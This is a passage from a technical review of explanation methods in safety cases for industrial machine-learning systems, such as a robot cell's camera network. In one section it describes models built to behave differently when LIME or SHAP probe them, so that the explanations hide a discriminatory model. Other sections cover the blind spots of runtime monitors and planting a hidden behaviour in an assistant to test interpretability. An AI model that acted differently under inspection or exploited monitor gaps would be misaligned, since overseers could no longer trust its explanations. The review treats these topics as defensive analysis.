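Recent papers extend these methods to other kinds of AI. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to models that learn by trial and reward, and *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers driving models that combine vision, language and action. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review safety arguments. A language model might catch a claim without supporting evidence, but someone would still have to check whether a heat map is faithful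 to the model it explains.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives explanation a more formal place. Its classification of the parts of a safety case includes causal or explanatory arguments and "mechanistic" evidence. These categories would help a developer label what an explanation is for, but not decide how much weight it deserves. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, which has little in common with a moving robot arm.

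*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, distinguishes the safety argument from the safety case, which also includes the supporting documents. The distinction matters for explanations because they are easy to produce in bulk. Adding 10,000 heat maps to the documents does nothing for the argument until somebody states which claim the maps support and why.

These reports describe methods and individual cases. They can show that a team is able to build such an argument, and sometimes that the work uncovered a problem, but showing that explanations reduce accidents would require comparing similar systems with and without them. If robot cells without explanations injured someone once in 1,000 years of operation and explanations halved that rate, a study would need about 47,000 cell-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5%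 significance level. Experiments on intermediate results, such as how many faults engineers find, are far more practical.

### When the explanation is the hazard

An explanation can also cause harm. Jia and colleagues argue that their methods were reasonable choices, but they do not analyse what would happen if a clinician acted on a bad explanation. In the robot cell, the operator's panel shows a box around the supposed person and a reason for slowing the arm. The operator can also use the panel to switch the camera off. The arm then runs at full speed, and only the scanner protects people. The team can examine the panel with guide words, as it did for the camera.

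| Guide word | Possible cause | Possible effect | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The display software crashes while the controller keeps slowing the arm | The operator sees no reason for the slowdown, assumes a false detection and switches the camera off while a colleague is behind the pallets | A blank panel defaults to "Assume a person is present" |
| Wrong | The panel draws its box from a different frame and marks a jacket on a chair | She removes the jacket, believes the zone is clear and overrides the slowdown | The panel uses the same frame and output that triggered the slowdown, and the team tests it with staged scenes |
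| Late | A saliency map takes four seconds to compute | She takes the explanation of the last slowdown for the current one | Each message shows its time and disappears when the event ends, and engineers compute saliency maps offline |
| Misleading | A faithful heat map covers a worker's torso, because the network responds to the vest | She concludes that the network recognises people and lets in a visitor without a vest | The panel shows no heat maps, and the entry rules list the clothing that the team has tested |
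| Overloading | The panel updates boxes, scores and maps 30 times a second | She stops looking and overlooks "Camera unreliable" | The panel shows one message per event, and warnings replace everything else |

Two established techniques could take this further. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts examine how each part of a system can fail and with what consequences. This suits the crashed display and the slow computation, but is less suited to the misleading heat map, because the software worked, the map was faithful and no part failed. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts start from control actions, such as switching off the camera, and identify when each would be unsafe and what could lead somebody to take it. For the misleading map, the cause is the operator's false belief about what the network recognises.

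The strongest safeguard is outside the panel. If switching the camera off automatically held the arm at its reduced speed, a bad explanation could no longer lead the operator to speed up the arm. She could still let a visitor into the cell by mistake, so the entry rules would remain necessary. In general, the team should first limit what a person can do based on an explanation, and then improve the explanation.

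Explanations can also mislead developers and assessors, and no interlock protects against that. An assessor who sees 200 convincing heat maps may approve a network that should have been rejected. The structure of the safety argument is the safeguard against this mistake.

### A saliency map in the argument

Suppose the robot cell's team wants to use saliency maps to show that the network does not depend on orange vests. Following the pattern of the ventilator case, the fragment could run:

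- Goal: the camera network detects people in the three-metre zone whatever they are wearing. Context: the clothing that staff and visitors may wear, this floor plan and this version of the network.
  - Strategy: argue from measured misses and from what the network responds to.
    - Goal: the miss rate is within its limit for every type of clothing. Solution: tests on new pictures of people with and without vests.
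    - Goal: in the sampled frames, the "person" score depends mainly on the body and not on the vest. Solution: saliency maps for 400 frames.
      - Goal: the saliency method is faithful for this network. Solution: results of faithfulness tests.

The 400 maps directly support only the claim about the sampled frames. Even that claim needs further evidence:

- The team chose the frames at random before looking at any maps, and included people whom the network missed.
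- The team fixed in advance what "mainly" means and can justify the threshold.
- When the team digitally recolours or removes the vest, the score changes about as much as the map predicts.
- Engineers who do not know the hoped-for result read the maps the same way.
- The mapping software works correctly, and the team produces new maps whenever it retrains the network.

The two supports for the top goal may not be independent, although they appear so in the fragment. If the team took the test pictures and the saliency frames from the same summer recordings, neither set would show people in heavy winter coats. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that Goal Structuring Notation in general has no precise rule for combining supports that depend on each other. Until the team can show independence, the assessor should count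 the maps as a small addition to the tests.

Saliency maps that centre on the vest deserve more weight, because they cast doubt on the top goal even if every test has passed. The assessor can also remove the saliency branch and check whether the remaining evidence still supports the top goal. If it does not, the team needs more tests on clothing to measure the missing error rates, because more maps would not provide them.

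## Experiments on whether explanations are accurate and expose faults

The safety argument for the robot cell included a claim that the saliency method is faithful for the camera network, supported by "results of faithfulness tests". Such tests are hard to design because nobody has the correct explanation to compare a saliency map with. Researchers therefore set up cases in which they know at least part of the correct explanation in advance.

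### Destroying the network on purpose

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests on image classifiers. In the first, the researchers replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers after another, starting at the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal when those weights are replaced. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, so that a handwritten 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

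Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients, as it should, and those from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. It hardly changed the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, or from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps.

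After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and a blank image, so the picture remains visible whatever the network does. But the positive and negative scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original map (1 for the same ordering of pixels, about 0 for unrelated orderings) fell to zero almost at once.

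An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training data, produced masks much like those of the methods that failed. A worker in front of a plain factory floor has strong edges, so a map that neatly traces her outline can look like proof that the network recognises people, even though an untrained network might have produced the same map. Other quality measures don't reliably detect this problem. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the failing methods had scored well on several of them.

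Later researchers have widely adopted the tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them from classifiers to networks that also locate objects, as the robot cell's camera network does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable, reports low similarity between the maps before and after, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass both tests perfectly and explain nothing. Failing is a good reason to reject a method, but passing is only weak evidence that a map is right. The weight test takes little enough computation for a team to run it on its own network before looking at any maps.

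### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

The altered inputs on which LIME and SHAP rely are often unlike anything in the real data, and Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this. They started with a model $f$ that decided purely on race or gender, added a harmless model $\psi$, and trained a detector to recognise altered inputs. The combined model is

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

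Decisions about real people come from $f$, but LIME and SHAP mostly query $\psi$, so their explanations describe $\psi$ instead. Carmakers have cheated on diesel emissions tests in the same way, using software that detected a test and ran the engine more cleanly until it ended.

The researchers tested the attack on records of criminal defendants (the COMPAS dataset), crime figures for American communities, and data on German loan applicants. The table shows how often the attack moved the feature that actually decided the outcome out of first place in the explanation.

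| Dataset | LIME, one decoy feature | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Real cases where the SHAP version still decided like $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | not tried | 80% |

SHAP was harder to fool than LIME, partly because its scores have to add up to a fixed total, which spreads influence over several features. The combined model used against SHAP also disagreed with $f$ on up to a quarter of real cases, while the one used against LIME matched $f$ on all of them.

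These experiments used small tables and deliberately crude models, so the percentages do not carry over to camera images, but the weakness does. When LIME greys out half of a frame from the robot cell, the network scores an image unlike any in its training data, and its output may have little to do with how it treats real frames. The explanation can therefore be wrong even if no one designed the model to deceive.

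The experiment also suggests a defence, because the attack failed when the detector could not tell altered inputs from real ones. An assessor who suspects that the network relies on the orange vests should ask for realistic edits, such as the same worker in a grey vest, and check the network's score. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for an explanation method that resists the attack, using the COMPAS results as its reference. For a safety case, it seems simpler not to let approval depend on LIME or SHAP when the supplier had a reason to hide something.

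### When two methods disagree

Engineers often run several explanation methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature had raised or lowered the output.

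The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negative rank correlations on multiple cases, which means that one ranking was partly the reverse of the other. For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of the picture or single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture), which scored pixels.

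Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives a fault probability of 0.99 for any vibration above 8 millimetres per second, and the machine is at 10. The gradient is zero, because a slight increase in vibration doesn't change the output. SHAP gives vibration a high score, because the output would be far lower at a typical reading.

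Users rarely have a sound way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to about 25 practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. None of these people were safety engineers, but a developer with several conflicting explanation maps and a deadline would be tempted to put the most reassuring one in the safety case. The team should therefore record which method it will use, and what it wants to find out, before it computes any maps.

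*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different methods give similar explanations of its outputs. This would make reports more consistent, and the paper sensibly treats explanations as one signal among several. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement produced by training is poor evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model.

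### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the problems with SHAP and Integrated Gradients come from their mathematics. Both methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on that input's function.

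A model with one input is enough to see the problem. Suppose vibration is now 6 millimetres per second and the baseline is a machine at rest. Model A gives a fault probability of 0.1 at rest and rises steadily through 0.7 at 6. Model B also starts at 0.1, climbs to 0.9 at 4 and has fallen back to 0.7 by 6. Completeness fixes the score for both:

$$0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$$

A slight increase in vibration raises the alarm level in model A but lowers it in model B, which is the dangerous one. An engineer who sees only the score cannot tell which model she has.

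Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many inputs. Take any two ways in which a model might react near the current reading, such as "more vibration raises the output" and "more vibration lowers it", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution alone. Let specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the first is true, and sensitivity its guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then

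$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and the theorem shows that the attributions can't be guaranteed to do better. The guarantee would have to hold for every model of the chosen type, including awkward ones like model B. The proof applies only to types flexible enough to contain these models, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't cover linear models, for which the attributions are reliable.

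To check whether the methods also fail on models produced by real training, unlike model B, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results are less of a concern because each feature was a single pixel, and engineers working on a robot cell don't need to know the effect of one pixel. The tabular results matter more to industry, where engineers routinely read a SHAP score near zero as "this sensor has no effect".

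The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to state the question exactly and then query the model many times. Suppose the question is whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$ when one input changes by up to $\delta$, and that $L$ is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and detects a real dependence with probability of at least

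$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Exceeding 90% for ten inputs takes about 20,000 queries, or about 11 minutes on a network that processes 30 frames a second. This is infeasible for every pixel of a frame, but a question about vests has only a few dimensions, such as colour, brightness and how much of the vest is visible. Once a team has stated the question in those terms, it can skip the attribution and run the test.

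*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can always be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same bearing nearly always agree. One training run produces a model that relies mostly on sensor A, and another produces an equally accurate model that relies mostly on sensor B. A faithful ranking puts A first for one model and B first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one sensor above the other, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one of the models. This is essentially the whole proof, and the paper includes a computer-checked version.

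This matters in practice because industrial plants have many correlated sensors. The ventilator model's ranking had two airway pressures near the top, and retraining could well swap them without making the model less safe. An assessor who saw the order change after an update might suspect a fault that isn't there. Averaging over many trained models makes a ranking more stable, but the plant runs only one of those models, and the average may not describe it.

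### Rudin's case for readable models only

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but rely on different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the American data, so a surrogate model could imitate the predictions with a rule about race, although the original model doesn't use race.

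Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A developer who adds an explanation model to an opaque model must also debug both.

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in which each input has a meaning. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection records, repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were simple ones.

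Simple models also need fewer inputs. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting rearrest, uses more than 130 factors and is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. If a model uses 130 independent sensors and each has a 1% chance of a wrong reading, about 73% of the sets of readings it receives will contain at least one error.

The ventilator study is evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance, because its neural network clearly outperformed logistic regression although every input had a clinical meaning. Rudin would presumably answer that the comparison used a fixed dataset, without the rounds of reading and correcting that helped in New York. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the trade-off arguably doesn't exist, while TR 5469 says that it sometimes occurs.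 A team monitoring a compressor can't settle this from the literature, but it can build a readable model first and measure how much better an opaque one performs.

Image data provides a stronger counterargument. Delseny and colleagues note that linear models perform poorly on complex or high-dimensional problems, and that combinations of trees are inefficient on data such as images, where neural networks are effective. Sound is an intermediate case. A microphone on a gearbox produces thousands of numbers a second that mean nothing individually, but engineers can convert them into the energy in a few frequency bands and write a short rule using those values. There is no comparable list of quantities that describes a worker crouching behind a pallet. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and suggests building some forms of it into the network itself.

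A model can be hard to understand even when each of its parts is readable. Delseny and colleagues give the example of 1990s expert systems, whose if-then rules a specialist could inspect and correct one at a time. As the rules multiplied, users could no longer follow how the system selected and combined them, and a list of the rules that had fired was not a sufficient explanation. Large decision trees have the same problem.

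Rudin's rule is a good default for models that use a few dozen sensor readings, and a developer who departs from it should have to show that doing so improves performance. The rule would effectively ban the camera network, and that would reduce safety if the scanner protects people less well alone than with the camera.

### Sorting failures with heat maps

An explanation may lead engineers to a fault that they can confirm by testing, even if nobody can confirm the accuracy of the explanation itself. The most developed attempt to turn this into a procedure is HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), from Lionel Briand's research group. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, a supplier of in-car sensing systems, and described it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020).

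IEE has to identify the situations in which its products could be unsafe. One of its networks estimates where a driver is looking. It was right on 96% of 132,630 simulated test images, which left 5,371 failures for somebody to examine. HUDD reduces that work as follows:

1. It computes a heat map for each failing image at every internal layer of the network, showing how much each neuron contributed to the wrong output.
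2. It measures how far apart the heat maps of each pair of images are.
3. It starts with every image in its own cluster and keeps merging similar clusters, then selects the layer that gives the tightest groups.
4. Engineers look at a few images from each cluster and try to name the cause.
5. HUDD searches a pool of new, unlabelled images for those whose heat maps resemble the clusters. Engineers label these, and the team retrains the network, duplicating images from rare clusters so that every cause gets equal weight.

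The heat maps come from Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation, which starts with the output score and shares it out backwards. If $R_l$ is the relevance of neuron $l$ in one layer and $z_{il}$ is the contribution that neuron $i$ in the layer below made to it, then neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_l \frac{z_{il}}{\sum_k z_{kl}}\, R_l$$

The researchers tested HUDD on six networks. To estimate the inspection effort, they assumed that engineers look at five images per cluster. Each baseline had the same number of new images to label but did not use HUDD to select them.

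| Network | Failing images | Clusters | Share to inspect | Accuracy before | After HUDD | After the better baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% |
| Closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 13.8% | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% |
| Head pose | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% |
| Face landmarks | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% |
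| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 8.4% | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

The headline improvement of 30 percentage points, for face landmarks, came almost entirely from having more training images. As a retraining method, HUDD improved only modestly on the better baseline, by between 0.30 and 2.08 points.

The clusters are more interesting for hazard analysis. A simulator had generated the images for four of the networks, so the researchers could look up the settings behind each failure. In 13 of 15 clusters for gaze direction and 15 of 17 for head pose, but only 8 of 14 for closed eyes, the images shared a setting close to a value that the researchers had listed in advance as likely to cause errors. Some of the remaining clusters were still informative, such as two for head pose that contained faces with visible white teeth, which the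 training images lacked.

One gaze cluster showed eyes looking straight ahead, which was not among the eight directions the network could output. Retraining would not fix this because the fault was in the specification. A hazard analysis that covered only the network's accuracy could easily have missed it.

*HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) claims that the tool identifies all distinct root causes of errors, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that most clusters point to a plausible cause. A cause that produces no failures in the test set also produces no cluster. The 2020 study did not measure how much time engineers save and left that for later work.

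The group has since developed two successors. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, which clusters failing images by features from a separate, general-purpose image network instead of by heat maps. It therefore needs no access to the internals of the model under test. *Simulator-based Explanation and Debugging of Hazard-triggering Events in DNN-based Safety-critical Systems* (2022) presents SEDE, which uses a simulator to generate images that resemble the failures, then learns rules in terms of the simulator's settings. An engineer might get a rule such as "head turned more than 40 degrees" instead of a folder of images, and could enter it directly in the hazard analysis. Retraining with SEDE improved accuracy by up to 18 points.

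*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) compares 99 pipelines for sorting a network's failures into groups. The best one clustered features from a pre-trained network, as SAFE does, and used no heat maps. This suggests that much of HUDD's value comes from grouping the failures, and that explaining the network's internal calculation may be unnecessary for grouping them.

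### Faults that nobody suspects

HUDD starts from known failures, but a network that relies on orange vests may pass all its tests. Explanations are supposed to help most when tests don't reveal such a fault.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artificial cues in training images, confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to somebody who did not know about it. Attributions, concept methods and rankings of influential training images were all ineffective when the user did not already know what to look for, especially when the cue was one such as a blurred background, which has no outline for a map to highlight. Attributions also sometimes indicated reliance on a cue that the network did not use.

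In the robot cell, a dependence on the orange vest is easy to find, because an experienced engineer would suspect it before seeing any map and could test for it by photographing people without vests. But if most of the pictures with people came from one camera whose lens was slightly soft at the edges, the network could learn to associate softness with people. A saliency map would then spread its colour over the whole frame, and an engineer would probably put it down to noise. An explanation that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the network has no hidden dependence. Varied data from different cameras, seasons and sites gives better protection against dependences nobody has thought of.

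### How an engineer can check an explanation

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked concrete ways to produce evidence that an explanation is correct. Engineers now have several partial checks that can each expose a bad explanation but cannot prove a good one correct.

A deletion test hides the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Suppose the "person" score is 0.92, and covering the top 5% of pixels in grey lowers it to 0.35, while covering a random 5% lowers it only to 0.88. The difference suggests that the map has found pixels that matter, although grey patches are unnatural and may themselves have caused the drop. ROAR (Remove and Retrain) addresses this by also removing the highlighted features from the training data and retraining. The patches are then no longer unfamiliar to the network, but the retrained network is different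 from the one in the cell. For a safety case, realistic edits to the frame, such as recolouring a vest, are usually the better compromise.

Planted faults test the explanation and its reader together. The team trains some copies of the network with a deliberate flaw, for example by adding a small sticker to every picture that contains a person, and some copies without it. Engineers who don't know which is which study the maps and say which networks look faulty. If they flag 14 of 20 flawed networks and 6 of 20 sound ones, the team can work out what a flag is worth. Starting from a 10% suspicion that the real network has such a flaw, a flag raises it to

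$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 21\%$$

and a clean report lowers it to about 4.5%. An assessor can do more with these figures than with 400 convincing pictures, though they apply only to flaws like the planted ones. The experiment of Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues is a reason to include flaws that leave no visible mark.

To check stability, the team adds a little camera noise or shifts the frame by a pixel and computes the map again. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work in which tiny changes to an input altered the explanation considerably while the prediction stayed the same. An investigator cannot use a map that changes this much. A stable map can still be unfaithful, since an edge detector's output is very stable but does not depend on the model. The team should also keep this check separate from retraining, because a faithful ranking of correlated sensors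 may legitimately change when the model is retrained.

Explanations are easier to check in process plants because engineers know much of the physics. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose comparing explanations with conservation laws, stability properties and known scaling relations as part of certification, and treating inconsistent attributions as a sign that the model is uncertain. In a compressor, for example, discharge temperature should rise with the pressure ratio, so an explanation that shows the model's temperature estimate falling as the ratio rises indicates an error.

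When an explanation conflicts with known physics, either the model has learned bad physics or the explanation misdescribes a good model. Given the results of Bilodeau and colleagues, the sign of a SHAP score is not reliable enough to settle which. An engineer can test the model directly by varying the pressure ratio in its input, keeping the other readings physically consistent with it, and seeing which way the output moves. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explainability can be illusory and needs rigorous validation. Their paper is a proposal, and it contains no experiment showing that physics checks on explanations catch more faults than direct tests of the model.

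### When the explanation is written in words

Some plants use language models as assistants, for instance to diagnose faults from maintenance logs and suggest repairs. These models can write out their reasoning, but the text may leave out what actually determined the answer. In the terms of the ISO/IEC draft on explainability, it may be a justification rather than a rationale. Vinuesa and colleagues argue that after-the-fact justifications, especially those that mimic human reasoning, can create a false sense of understanding.

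Engineers can also try to interpret the model's internal activity. Such an interpretation is a post-hoc explanation, so it needs the same kinds of checks as a saliency map. For example, a team could train a copy of the assistant to recommend replacing the bearing regardless of the logs, then test whether engineers can detect this behavior from the internal activity when it isn't apparent in the written reasoning.

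A maintenance engineer should therefore treat the written reasoning as a list of claims to check. If the assistant writes that a bearing is failing because its temperature rose by 12 degrees overnight, she can look up the temperature. If it did rise by that much, the diagnosis has some support, but this doesn't establish that the assistant used the temperature to reach it, or that the next diagnosis will be as sound.

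## Experiments on monitoring models in operation

A network will eventually get a frame wrong, however long a team tests it before release. A runtime monitor watches the model in operation and triggers a safe reaction when the output shows signs of being unreliable. Explanation methods could provide attributions that either serve as the alarm signal or show staff why another signal raised the alarm.

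### Model, monitor, switch and fallback

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 describes an architecture with four parts. The learned model performs the task, and the monitor checks for signs of failure. When the monitor raises an alarm, a switch passes control to a fallback that uses no AI, such as a simpler controller or a power cut. In the robot cell, the model is the camera network, and the fallback could be a rule that stops the arm whatever the network outputs. The safety argument then does not require an explanation of the network, but it does depend on the monitor detecting the failure, the switch working and the stationary arm being safe.

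The alarm must come early enough for the fallback to reach a safe state. A robot arm swinging a casting at full speed needs time to brake, so a correct alarm can come too late. If the monitor is also a learned model, it could share a weakness with the model it monitors, so developers following TR 5469 should consider how independent the two are.

TR 5469 also describes a design without an alarm, in which conventional software always limits the model's output to a safe range. If the range is very narrow, the model merely imitates this software, and the company gains little from using the model.

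### What monitors check

Monitors differ in the evidence they use, and each kind has a blind spot.

| What the monitor checks | Example in the robot cell | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Input (out-of-distribution detection) | The frame is darker than almost every training picture | A miss in an ordinary, well-lit frame |
| Internal activity | Values in a late layer fall outside the range seen during correct detections | An error with normal-looking activity |
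| Confidence | The "person" score is close to the threshold | A confident error |
| Output plausibility | A detected person vanishes from one frame to the next | A worker whom the network never detects at all |
| Data drift | Average brightness has moved away from the training data over several weeks | A single bad frame |

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry publications and distinguishes three kinds of drift. In data drift, the inputs change, for instance because a compressor has new sensors that read slightly high. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, for instance because the plant switches to cheaper bearings that fail at a lower vibration. In label drift, the distribution of the model's predictions changes. Correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so teams use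 data drift and label drift as stand-ins for accuracy. Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring drift and performance is more mature than monitoring responsible use, and that automated, customisable tools are scarce. Their main findings concern the state of practice, not whether explanations make a monitor more accurate.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose a plant has 42 robot cells, so that people walk into a camera's zone about 10,000 times a day. The network misses one person in 1,000, or ten a day. A monitor catches 90% of those misses and stops the arm. The chance that a pass ends in a miss with no alarm is

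$$P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{no alarm} \mid \text{miss}) = \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.1 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

That leaves one undetected miss a day instead of ten. But if the monitor also raises false alarms on 2% of passes, the plant gets about 200 needless stops a day, or roughly five per cell. Only nine of the 209 daily alarms are real. Spending three minutes on each alarm would take more than ten hours a day.

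The improvement also falls far short of what SIL 1 requires. At ten entries an hour, one undetected miss in 10,000 entries means one every 1,000 hours in each cell, which is 100 times the SIL 1 ceiling. To get below that ceiling, a monitor would have to catch more than 99.9% of the misses, so the safety case would still depend heavily on the laser scanner.

Slowing the arm after an alarm, instead of stopping it, would reduce lost production. A false alarm during a pass would not affect output, because the arm should be slow then anyway. The plant would lose production only when the monitor raised an alarm over an empty zone.

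The 90% in the formula must be the share of the network's own misses that the monitor catches. A monitor might reject 90% of foggy images and still be useless if the network performs well in fog but misses crouching workers in good light. Measuring the right share takes a lot of data. If a monitor catches nine out of ten misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. With 300 misses and the same catch rate, it narrows to roughly 86% to 93%. Collecting 300 misses takes about 300,000 passes if the network misses one person in 1,000, and more if the network is better.

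### Monitors for a landing aircraft

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) scored monitors by how well they detected the errors of a network that locates the runway in images from a landing approach. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20% of the test images, counting badly placed boxes as errors.

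The experiment applied three monitors in sequence, none of which uses an explanation method. One checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. Another compares four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The last checks whether values in the network's final internal layer fall within the ranges seen in correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the experiment's results.

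| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught | Images rejected although the network was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 21% | 23% | 16% |
| Image properties | 19% | 20% | 15% |
| Internal activity | 11% | 20% | 7% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 31% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would catch about 41% of the errors, so catching 48% is a modest gain. On these images, only the internal-activity monitor was clearly better than chance, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would. Dario and colleagues take the rising total as a sign that the monitors complement each other, but the total would also rise if each monitor rejected images at random. They acknowledge that the monitors still discard too many usable images for safety-critical use.

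The next experiment added artificial fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images. With heavy noise, the image-property monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. In medium fog, the network's error rate rose only from 20% to 26%, yet the monitor rejected 79% of the images. The monitor detects unfamiliar images well, but the network can often still handle them. If the monitor in the robot plant caught 20% of the network's ordinary misses, as this one did, eight of the ten daily misses would remain undetected.

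### Attributions as the alarm signal

A monitor might predict failures better from an attribution than from the image alone, because the attribution also depends on the network. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an early attempt, in which a second model learned to predict a driving network's steering errors. It predicted them better from saliency maps than from the camera images.

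Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, developed a monitor that needs no examples of failure. They tested it in a driving simulator on a network that steers a car from camera images and had learned only in sunny weather. ThirdEye works as follows:

1. It computes a saliency map for each frame with SmoothGrad, using 20 noisy copies of the image.
2. It reduces each map to one number. The options are the map's average intensity, its change since the previous frame, or the error when an autoencoder that learned from normal maps reconstructs it.
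3. It takes the highest number in each window of about one second.
4. It raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold, which the team sets so that 5% of windows in normal driving would exceed it.

The idea behind the frame-to-frame score is that the map of an uncertain network changes more. (The published formula averages signed differences. Unless the software takes absolute values, a highlight that moved from the road to the trees with the same total intensity would therefore score zero.)

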